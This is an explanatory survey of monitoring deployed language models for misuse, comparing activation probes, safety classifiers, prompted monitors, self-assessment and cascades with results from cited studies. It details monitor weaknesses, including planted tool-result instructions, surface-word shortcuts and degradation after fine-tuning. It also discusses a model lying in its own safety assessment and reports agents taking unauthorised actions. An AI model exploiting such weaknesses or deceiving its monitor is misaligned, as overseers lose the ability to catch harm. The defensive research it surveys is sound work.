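The researchers tested the probes on 6,461 texts from six outside sources. These included conversations with harmful requests, agents using tools, doctors' reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Half the texts were labeled high-stakes. GPT-4o supplied these labels as well, so a probe could do well partly by learning to match GPT-4o's labeling. When the researchers checked 20 texts from each source by hand, their labels matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time and each other's 78% of the time. They also left ambiguous texts out of the test sets, which a real provider can't do.

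Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, with only small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, at over 0.95, and softmax was slightly ahead on the final test sets. Using only the last token consistently worked badly. Taking the highest token score, or the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens, came close to the best methods only on the doctor–patient conversations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, which would favour methods that use every token.

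On the six outside test sets, the attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916, compared with over 0.99 on synthetic test data. Probes on two smaller models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.913 and 0.887.

The researchers compared the probes with language models that read the text, some given only a prompt and others fine-tuned on the same synthetic messages. A prompted Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.929, slightly better than the probe on that model's activations. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B also beat the probe, while a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B and all the 1-billion-parameter models did worse.

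The gap was larger when each method wrongly flagged only 1% of low-stakes texts. The best probe then caught 43% of the high-stakes texts, and the best language model caught 55%. If a probe for harm performed like this on the provider's traffic, it would catch 43 harmful outputs a day along with 100,000 harmless ones. Reviewers who checked 500 of those flags a day at random would find a harmful output about every five days. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter to pass some cases to a more compute-intensive monitor.

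A few examples from the setting where people will use the probe can help a lot. Adding 32 labelled texts from the outside sources improved the probes, and adding more made them outperform the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because the researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples.

The probe mistakenly rated a question about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its rating once the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the score of a serious message, and phrases such as "minor wound", which often marked low stakes in the synthetic data, could do the same. Among the mental health posts, the probe raised false alarms on short remarks with no context, such as "What's the schedule?" It also missed cases where the stakes depended on who was using the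 answer. For example, a request for a share price looks routine unless an agent is supplying prices to a trading firm.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* studies a narrower problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring each user prompt or multi-turn conversation as a whole. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 short examples and a few multi-turn ones. They then tested the probes on several kinds of traffic that differed from the training data, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens because the researchers had surrounded a request with whole code repositories.

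The earlier designs did much worse on long prompts, as the arithmetic above would suggest. A probe with mean pooling missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

An earlier fix kept a running average of the token scores, in which the newest token counts for half, and used the highest value the average reached. This caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

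The researchers tried two other ways of pooling. MultiMax uses several sets of weights, called heads, takes the highest token score for each head and adds them up:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\; v_h^\top y_j$$

Here y_j is the activation for token j after it has passed through a small neural network, and v_h holds the weights for head h. The probe the researchers selected for further tests instead computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. For a single head, with attention weights α and token scores v, this is

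$$f_{\text{rolling}}=\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

In the example with the 50-token passage, some ten-token window would lie entirely inside the passage and average 6, however long the full text was. With equal attention weights, a window with one token scoring 6 and nine scoring −2 would average only −1.2, so a single odd word would be less likely to raise an alarm.

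They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search independently produced a form of MultiMax. The table compares the main designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier on the prompts.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
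|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Ten-token attention windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% |
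| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The new designs did about as well when trained only on short examples. The choice of design mattered much more than the random starting point for training. The researchers trained each probe from 100 starting points, and picking the best one on validation data typically lowered the overall error by 0.3 percentage points. The best design's error was 3.9 points lower than the mean probe's.

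The ten-token probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns, twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had reworded as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. Many of the study's results have wide error bars, so the ranking of the better designs is uncertain.

False alarms would be the immediate problem for the provider with 500 reviews. A rate of 0.7% would produce 70,000 a day, and even AlphaEvolve's 0.1% would produce 10,000. The researchers had set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. When they counted it as 50 times as bad, the ten-token probe's false-alarm rate fell to 0.2%, still about 40 times the rate the provider would need, and the probe missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%.

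### Harm, or just the words that go with it?

A probe learns whatever separates the harmful texts in its training data from the harmless ones. That could be harm itself, or a topic, tone or writing style that the harmful examples happen to share.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for malicious requests mostly learn such surface patterns. Their probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used for training. On two other sets of harmful requests, the probes detected at most 43%, and in some cases almost none.

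In another test, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these requests. When GPT-4o rephrased a sample of them, the probes classified at least 83% correctly, so the original phrasing had evidently caused the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

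These failures are serious, but they may come more from how the researchers trained the probes than from what activations contain. Each probe learned from one set of harmful requests and one set of everyday instructions. If none of the harmless instructions ask how to kill anything, a probe can use the word "kill" to tell the two sets apart. The probes also mainly read the last token, which was the weakest option in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cutoff, so a probe whose scores all dropped on a new dataset would fail even if it still ranked the harmful requests above the harmless ones.

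Wang and colleagues also found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, but they tested both on texts from the same datasets as the training data, where word counts might be enough. When McKenzie and colleagues made a similar comparison on their outside test sets, the probe did far better than a word-based classifier. Their probe must have learned something beyond vocabulary, although the emergency exit example shows that vocabulary still affects it.

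In Google's tests, the ten-token probe flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary prompts, so it was partly responding to the topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, flagged 14% of the same questions, so the problem isn't limited to probes.

Evidence from other tasks is also mixed on whether probes work on inputs unlike their training data. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses a probe to detect when a model has linked a detail in its prompt to the wrong item. Without retraining, the probe outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models tested when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of distracting material, and on five of the six when they made two changes at once. But in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained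 ordinary probes to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct. The AUROC was 0.78 on problems like those in training and 0.63 on a different set of maths problems.

Probes seem able to generalise to new wording and new sources when the training data is varied, but this isn't guaranteed. The provider would probably benefit most from adding harmless outputs that look dangerous to the training data, since these would otherwise fill the top of the review queue. Its reviewers identify such examples every day when they clear false alarms.

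### When a score of 0.9 does not mean 90%

The sigmoid makes a probe's output look like a probability, but often it isn't one. One reason is that a probe with 8,192 weights and 8,000 training examples can usually separate the two classes perfectly. Training can then keep reducing the loss by making the weights larger, which pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 whether or not such confidence is justified on new texts. Probes can also give scores that are too low, as McKenzie and colleagues' probes mostly did on the outside test sets, judged by GPT-4o's labels.

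Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort texts into groups with similar scores, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of positive cases, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_k-\bar y_k\bigr|$$

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that predict whether medical statements are correct. The probes ranked the statements well, but their average calibration error was 0.341, and good calibration usually means an error below 0.05. The researchers then used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, α and β, on separate labelled data and replaces the score f with σ(αf + β). This reduced the error to 0.135. For one language model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on writing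 style, so a single threshold would have worked badly.

Probes can be well calibrated. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), the calibration error was 0.010 or less on all four kinds of text in a small test. Developers can also aim for calibration from the start, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) does with probes that estimate how likely a language model's verdict is to be right.

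Even a calibration error of 0.010 could be far too large for the provider. Over 10 million outputs a day, the scores could add up to about 100,000 expected harmful outputs when there are only 100. A monitor that gave every output a score of 0.00001 would have no calibration error but would be useless for choosing what to review.

It would be better to check calibration among the outputs that people read. If the top 500 scores add up to 200 and reviewers find 40 harmful outputs among those 500, the scores in that range are about five times too high, assuming the reviewers missed nothing. Correcting the scores with Platt scaling keeps the outputs in the same order (as long as α is positive), so it changes which outputs people read only if the provider ranks them by value per minute.

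### When the model changes

A probe's weights are only meaningful for the model whose activations it learned from. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activations per layer. The probes did no better than chance because the two models encode information differently.

Updating a single model can also make its probes less accurate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes prompts, private information and requests a model should refuse, and then updated the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and pushed the AUROC below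 0.70 in 14%.

The probes for private information degraded most and those for refusals least. For harmful requests, the median AUROC loss across all updates was only 0.024, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. A provider that checked only AUROC after an update could easily miss the drop in recall.

Smaller technical changes matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tests the effect of changing the batch size or numerical precision a provider uses to process requests. When the probes read only the prompt, these changes altered fewer than one verdict in a thousand. Once the model started writing, the rounding differences they caused sometimes changed the words it generated, which could also change the probe's verdict.

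Fine-tuning seems to move the signal more often than it destroys it. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the result. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though Duan counted a case as repaired if the probe recovered half of the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. None of these updates was meant to fool a probe, and training a model to keep its probe scores low could have quite different effects.

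Bakker and Louizos have a way to carry a probe over to an entirely different model. They choose several hundred reference texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by how far its activations point away from those of each anchor. If g(x) is the list of activations from all layers for text x, the distance to anchor a_k is the angle

$$r_k(x)=\arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_k)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_k)\rVert}$$

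Two models may encode a text differently, yet the text may still resemble the same anchors in both. A probe trained on the angles between a text's encoding and those of the anchors can therefore work on a new model without new labels, after that model processes the anchors once.

In tests on unsafe replies, moving the probes to another model in the same pool of six lowered the average AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86 on one dataset and from 0.88 to 0.84 on another. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell more sharply. On models from other families, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.88. When predicting whether a maths solution would be right, probes moved to GPT-OSS-20B did little better than chance, although probes trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.79. The provider would need labelled outputs from the new model to know how well the moved probes work on it.

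## What do text classifiers and the model's own judgement add?

A probe gives reviewers a score without an explanation. If a 200-step agent run scores 0.9, someone still has to find the step that raised the score, and that step may turn out to be harmless. A monitor that processes the text can quote the suspicious passage and include an explanation of what is wrong with it. It also works without access to the activations. But it takes more computation than a probe, and it also misses some problems.

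### Small classifiers trained for safety

The text classifiers that need the least compute are small language models trained to sort conversations into safe and unsafe under a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, and one version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has 8 billion. The provider can use the probability the classifier gives to the word "unsafe" as a risk score. This score can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so it causes fewer ties than a rating from 1 to 10.

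An 8-billion-parameter classifier takes far more computation than a probe, but a handful of chips could still run it on all the provider's daily outputs. The classifier gives the reviewer a verdict and perhaps the category of harm, but no account of what happened.

These classifiers do badly on kinds of harm that their policy leaves out. Pramod and colleagues tested 14 prompted language models and three small classifiers as monitors on their Oxford benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts. The benchmark covers two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In the other, an agent obeys an instruction planted in a tool's result.

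On split-up requests, Llama Guard 4 had an AUROC of 0.91 and Qwen3Guard 0.90. On planted instructions, their scores dropped to 0.80 and 0.63. Neither classifier has a category for an agent that obeys a planted instruction. When the researchers gave Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's own list of harms, its AUROC on split-up requests rose to 0.93, but its AUROC on planted instructions stayed at 0.80.

A policy can also be too broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that when the company launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. It accepted the many false positives it expected because misuse in biology could be so serious. Users whose questions go to a weaker model still get an answer, but a review team that received every biology question would have no time for other outputs.

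### A language model that reads the whole record

A provider can instead give a general-purpose language model the full transcript and tell it what to look for. This needs no training data, and the provider can change the instructions in minutes. The model's output also gives reviewers much more information. Most of the prompted monitors in the main Oxford comparisons wrote two or three sentences of reasoning before each score. The prompted classifier in *Prefix Probing* (2025) returns a risk label, a probability, the relevant categories and a short rationale in a fixed format, which makes the results easy to sort.

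Another design, called extract-and-evaluate, uses one call to the model to pick out at least five word-for-word quotations from the transcript that bear on whether the agent is behaving suspiciously. A separate call then scores the agent using only the quotations and the original task. For a long run, quotations are probably more useful to a reviewer than a summary, because the reviewer can find them in the transcript and check them.

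The cost depends heavily on how often the monitor reads. Pramod and colleagues give it as

$$\text{cost} = \kappa_{\text{in}} \sum_{t} \ell(V_t) + \kappa_{\text{out}}\, N \sum_{t} \ell(o_t)$$

Here t indexes the points at which the monitor gives a score, V_t is the text it reads at that point, o_t is the text it writes, and ℓ counts tokens. The two κs are the prices of reading and writing a token, and N is the number of ratings the monitor averages.

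Suppose an agent run has 72 messages of 100 tokens each. A monitor that reads the run once at the end processes 7,200 tokens. If it instead rereads everything so far after each new message, it processes 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 72) = 262,800 tokens, or 36.5 times as many. Waiting until the run is over avoids nearly all of this reading, but then the monitor can't stop anything the agent does. Even a single reading is expensive if the monitor is as capable as the model it watches. The research round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that this could double the cost of running the model.

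Prompted monitors can also break without anyone noticing. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used up its output allowance on reasoning and never gave a score, so the software recorded the lowest possible one. One monitor's AUROC was 0.500 with these settings and 0.967 once the researchers had turned the reasoning off. They suggest counting how many different scores a monitor gives, which a provider can do without any labels, because this number had dropped from 303 to 10 when the monitor failed.

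### Judging what the agent did

The question in the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. When Pramod and colleagues gave Gemma 4 the conversation so far and asked how malicious the tasks were as a whole, its AUROC was 0.96 on split-up requests but only 0.52 on planted instructions, barely better than guessing. When they asked it to rate the agent's latest action, with everything else as context, its AUROC was 0.95 on split-up requests and 0.99 on planted instructions. The same change raised Qwen3.6's AUROC on planted instructions from 0.69 to 0.99.

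The test's design explains this result. Every transcript in the second part of the benchmark contains a planted instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. A monitor that judges the content therefore finds the same malicious text in both harmful and harmless transcripts. Most real traffic contains no planted instructions, so such a monitor would score above 0.52 at separating successful attacks from ordinary outputs, but it would also fill the review queue with failed attacks.

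Refusals cause a similar problem. The researchers copied harmful transcripts up to the point where the agent first committed to something harmful, then had the agent refuse instead. On nearly all the models they tried, the monitor that judged the tasks as a whole flagged 82% to 99% of these transcripts. It typically scored the refusal message itself 8 or 9 out of 10, apparently because declining to help with fraud confirms that the user wanted fraud. Monitors that judged actions almost never flagged the refusal, but on most models they still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts because of earlier steps.

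A provider may want to know about users who keep asking for forbidden things. But a refused request does no harm, so reviewing it shouldn't take the place of reviewing a request that the model carried out.

Small models can do some of this monitoring. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen monitor that judged actions had an AUROC of 0.90 on split-up requests, close to the 0.95 of a 27-billion-parameter version. The gap was wider on planted instructions, where the smaller model scored 0.81 and the larger one 0.98.

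All these results come from synthetic transcripts. A single Gemma model wrote the agents' messages and made up the tools' replies, so real agents may be harder to judge. The benchmark also allows a false positive rate of up to 10%, which is 2,000 times the provider's 0.005%.

### Does the flag come in time?

Most benchmarks give a monitor credit for flagging a harmful run at any point. Pramod and colleagues also measure whether the first flag comes at a useful moment. They define a harm window that opens at E, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. It closes at X, the first tool call once the agent has committed to the overall goal, which is when the harm happens. In the phishing transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. If t* is the monitor's first flag, the measure is the share of harmful runs for which

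$$E \le t^* \le X$$

The table shows the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Each figure uses the best threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split-up requests: flagged | Flagged in the window | Planted instructions: flagged | Flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only, action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Conversation so far, tasks as a whole | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | – |
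| Conversation so far, latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Extracted quotations, action | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitors caught most of the split-up requests, but at best half of the first flags fell inside the window. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold on the same data. When they set the threshold beforehand on separate harmless runs, the share fell from 49.5% to 37.8% for the extract-and-evaluate monitor and from 43.3% to 21.4% for the monitor that judged the latest action.

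Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Late flags occurred in at most 3% of harmful runs. Of the 21 early flags the researchers read, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing email or looking for a target's credentials. In two other cases, the label for the start of the harm was probably a few steps late. The remaining flag had no basis.

Flagging preparation early can help human review because the reviewer has more time to step in, but there is less evidence to judge. For example, a draft email asking staff for their passwords could be part of a security exercise. The measure is therefore better suited to automatic blocking, where stopping an agent too soon ruins legitimate work, than to choosing what people review.

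The median window is ten messages for split-up requests and two for planted instructions. If an agent sends a message every five seconds, a reviewer would have under a minute to respond to a split-up request and about ten seconds to respond to a planted instruction. At that speed, even a well-timed flag is no use unless software pauses the agent until a person can review it.

### Asking the model that held the conversation

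A monitor spends most of its computation reading a conversation that the original model has already read. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic avoids this by asking Claude to assess its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction such as "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

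The method takes little extra compute because of the KV cache, where a language model stores some of its intermediate results for every token so that it needn't compute them again for the next one. Right after a reply, the results for the whole conversation are still in memory. If the conversation is 2,000 tokens long, the instruction 20 and the assessment 10, the model has to process only 30 more tokens, or 1.5% of the conversation's length.

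This is close to the real figure, according to a Chinese technology column on the study, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). The column puts the extra computation at under 2%, while separate safety models can take nearly a quarter of a system's computing power. Users don't see the assessments, which don't become part of the later conversation.

Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 against a stronger prompted classifier. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations the classifier flagged as possibly harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. They report that self-assessment improves as models do. In the column's comparison of four model sizes, recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

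Language models seem to have some ability to judge their own text without special training. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) asked an open 8-billion-parameter model every 32 tokens whether its partial answer was harmful, and the model separated harmful from harmless text reasonably well. According to the column, Anthropic trained Claude for the task in two stages. Claude first learned from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had read the full safety rules. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for the correct format, verdict, categories and refusal status, and for priority scores close to the stronger model's.

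Claude also detected kinds of misuse that were missing from this training. When the researchers removed all the examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud, recall on the removed kind barely fell. This is an advantage over the small classifiers that failed on planted instructions, and over a probe, which learns only from the examples it gets.

A 1% false-positive rate would still give the provider 100,000 false alarms a day, so its reviewers would depend on the priority score. Anthropic also groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. Grouping can remove many false alarms. If each harmless conversation independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, an account with 20 of them would have an 18% chance of at least one flag but only a 0.1% chance of three or more. The flags are unlikely to be independent,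 though, because someone like a security researcher may ask alarming questions all day. Anthropic can add to the instruction a note listing the work such a user is allowed to do.

Self-assessment worked much less well when used to block in real time, cutting attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so Anthropic runs it in the background.

### Agreement with another classifier

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. If the stronger classifier flags 10,000 of the provider's outputs a day, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones, self-assessment would flag 7,800 of those 10,000. The 2,200 it leaves out could include anywhere from none to all of the 80 harmful outputs without changing the agreement rate. The 94% agreement on high-priority cases makes it unlikely that self-assessment would miss all 80, if the stronger classifier assigns priorities well.

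The stronger classifier called the other 20 harmful outputs harmless, so if self-assessment flagged one of them, the comparison would record a false positive. Self-assessment may also miss many of the same outputs as that classifier, because Claude learned the task from a stronger model and 凤凰网 notes that it inherits its teacher's blind spots.

Confirmed cases are better evidence that the method finds real harm. Zhang and colleagues say that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The column's examples include more than 100,000 serious child-abuse violations by a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and a group that used Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. These cases show that self-assessment catches misuse Anthropic's other monitors miss, but not how much misuse still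 goes undetected.

### When the model itself is the suspect

Self-assessment relies on the judgement of a model that may just have been fooled. If a false story convinced the model that a request was legitimate, that story is still there when the model rates the conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a small separate classifier understands less but is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate.

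This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because recognising harm and refusing to help with it are different abilities. *Prefix Probing* tests them separately, first asking a model whether a prompt is unsafe, then having the same model answer it without extra safety instructions. A model that goes along with a task may still describe it accurately when asked. Anthropic's results suggest that this happens often. According to the column, self-assessment has even recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions the user had not authorised.

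Self-assessment is harder to trust when the model is trying to hide what it did. If it can deceive the user in its reply, it can also lie in the assessment, and its incentive to lie is strongest for the outputs that reviewers most need to see. A high score, which reports a problem, is therefore much more informative than a low one. The provider can safely use high scores to add outputs to the review queue, but it shouldn't use low scores to remove outputs that another monitor has flagged. O'Shei similarly recommends combining self-checks with fixed controls that the model's arguments can't change.

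### When two signals are better than one

A second monitor helps if it catches harmful outputs that the first one misses. Its overall accuracy matters less. Suppose the 500 outputs that a probe ranks highest contain 60 of the day's 100 harmful ones, with 50 of them in the top 250. A text classifier is worse overall, but its top 250 contains 25 harmful outputs that are missing from the probe's top 250. Reviewers who read the top 250 from each list would find 75 harmful outputs instead of 60, with the same 500 reviews. If the classifier's top 250 had contained no harmful outputs beyond those in the probe's top 250, splitting the reviews this way would have lowered the total from 60 to 50.

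The way the provider combines the scores can throw this benefit away. *SafeLLM* (2025) takes a weighted average of an external classifier's score and the model's own evaluation:

$$f = \alpha P_{\text{classifier}} + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{self}}$$

With α = 0.5, an output that the classifier scores 0.9 and a misled model scores 0.05 gets 0.475, which ranks it below an output that both score 0.5. Averaging reduces random errors when both monitors respond to the same evidence, but it can rank an output too low when only one of them can detect it. Reserving some reviews for the outputs each monitor scores highest avoids this.

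Monitors are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence and were trained on different examples. Probes and text classifiers seem to partly complement each other, since *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that combining them can lower the cost and the error rate. They can still share false alarms. Google's probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both flagged too many harmless cybersecurity questions. Self-assessment should add more to a small independent classifier than to the large model used to train it.

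The provider can find out which monitor to trust when they differ by running both on the same outputs and having people read those on which they disagree. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) does this on a small scale, giving a small Qwen model 200 harmful prompts, once with its full KV cache and once with most of the cache deleted. With the reduced cache, a rule that matches typical refusal phrases counted 17.5 percentage points fewer refusals, while a trained classifier found no change in harmful replies. One person then labelled only the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed. This kind of comparison can't find harmful outputs that both monitors scored as safe.

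## When should a cheap monitor hand a case to a costlier one?

A provider can run its monitors as a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens every output and one that uses more screens only what the first passes on. Suppose the probe passes on everything it flags, about 1% of the day's traffic: 90 harmful outputs and 99,999 harmless ones. A language model then keeps 90% of the harmful outputs and 0.4% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 harmful and 400 harmless outputs, so about one in six is harmful, and reviewers have time to read them all.

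The language model needs little chip time because it reads few of the outputs. On one chip, the 8-billion-parameter model would take 44 hours to read all 10 million outputs but about 27 minutes to read 1% of them. A 70-billion-parameter model would take under four hours to read that 1%.

But the plan depends on the language model keeping only 0.4% of the harmless outputs that the probe flags. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the language model might keep 4%. Reviewers would then face 4,000 false alarms along with the 81 real cases, about eight times what they can read. If they picked 500 at random, they would find about 10 harmful outputs a day.

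### What the first stage rejects is lost

Let N be the number of outputs and π the prevalence. For each stage j, let r_j be the share of harmful outputs reaching that stage that it passes on, and f_j the same share for harmless outputs. After K stages,

$$\text{recall} = \prod_{j=1}^{K} r_j, \qquad \text{reviews needed} = N\Big[\pi\prod_{j=1}^{K} r_j + (1-\pi)\prod_{j=1}^{K} f_j\Big]$$

Each r_j is at most 1, so adding a stage can lower recall but never raise it. The probe in the example does not pass on 10 harmful outputs, so even a perfect language model would miss them. Three stages that each keep 90% of the harmful outputs they receive have a combined recall of 73%.

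The first threshold should therefore be looser than if the probe worked alone, but loosening it also makes the second stage's job harder. The table assumes the probe's recall rises from 70% to 97% as its threshold loosens.

| Harmless outputs the probe passes on | Harmful outputs it passes on | Chip time for an 8-billion-parameter model | False-positive rate that would leave 400 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
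| 0.1% | 70 | 3 minutes | 4% |
| 1% | 90 | 27 minutes | 0.4% |
| 5% | 97 | 2.2 hours | 0.08% |

At the strictest setting, reviewers can't find as many as 81 harmful outputs, however good the language model is. The loosest setting finds more than 81 only if the language model keeps at least 84% of the harmful outputs when its own threshold is five times stricter. The provider has to test the two thresholds together to find the best pair.

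### What a cascade saves

If the first monitor costs c₁ per output, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share q of the traffic, the average cost per output is

$$c_1 + q\,c_2$$

When q is small, the first stage uses most of the remaining compute. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that blocks exchanges between users and Claude that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one version, a small language model screened every exchange and passed about 10% (q = 0.1) to a model that used three times as much compute. If the larger model uses 1 unit per exchange, the system averages 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units per exchange, and the small model accounts for 77% of that.

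Anthropic then replaced the small model with a probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so total compute fell to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous total. The researchers measured this on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also compared the new system with three earlier ones.

| System | Compute, relative to the oldest system | Share of real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test attempts |
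|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 28% | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5 |

The last column is based on very few cases. Testers found only one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, so its lead over the others is uncertain. The compute savings are much clearer.

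For the provider in the example, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals a day, ten times its review budget. If only 100 outputs were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. The provider would need another way to rank the refusals before people could review any.

### When monitors make the same mistakes

It takes surprisingly little correlation between two monitors to overload the reviewers. Let f_a and f_b be their false-positive rates on all harmless traffic, and ρ the correlation between their false alarms. The share of harmless outputs that both flag is

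$$f_a f_b + \rho\sqrt{f_a(1-f_a)\,f_b(1-f_b)}$$

If two monitors have false-positive rates of 1% and 0.4% and their errors are independent, both would flag 0.004% of harmless outputs, or 400 a day out of 10 million. A correlation of just 0.06 between their false positives raises this to about 4,000 a day. The provider could easily miss such a small correlation if it tested each monitor separately, so it should measure the second monitor's false-positive rate on harmless outputs that the first has already flagged.

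Shared mistakes on harmful outputs have the opposite effect. If each monitor would miss 10 of the 100 harmful outputs, the cascade keeps 81 when the misses are independent and 90 when both monitors miss the same 10. The provider is therefore best off with monitors that raise different false alarms but flag the same harmful outputs, though it can't expect to find such a pair.

Language models often make the same mistakes as cheaper classifiers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted answer. All five judged whether texts such as essays and chatbot replies met particular criteria, in 5,003 cases that people had also judged. The language models' verdicts repeated 96.0% of the mistakes that one classifier, Jev, was most confident about, compared with the 50.3%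 expected if the errors were independent. For the other classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated how accurate cascades would have been if each classifier's least confident verdicts had gone to a language model. Even with thresholds optimized in hindsight, cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. With more expensive language models as the second stage, the largest gain was 1.7 points. The cascades did save money, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers.

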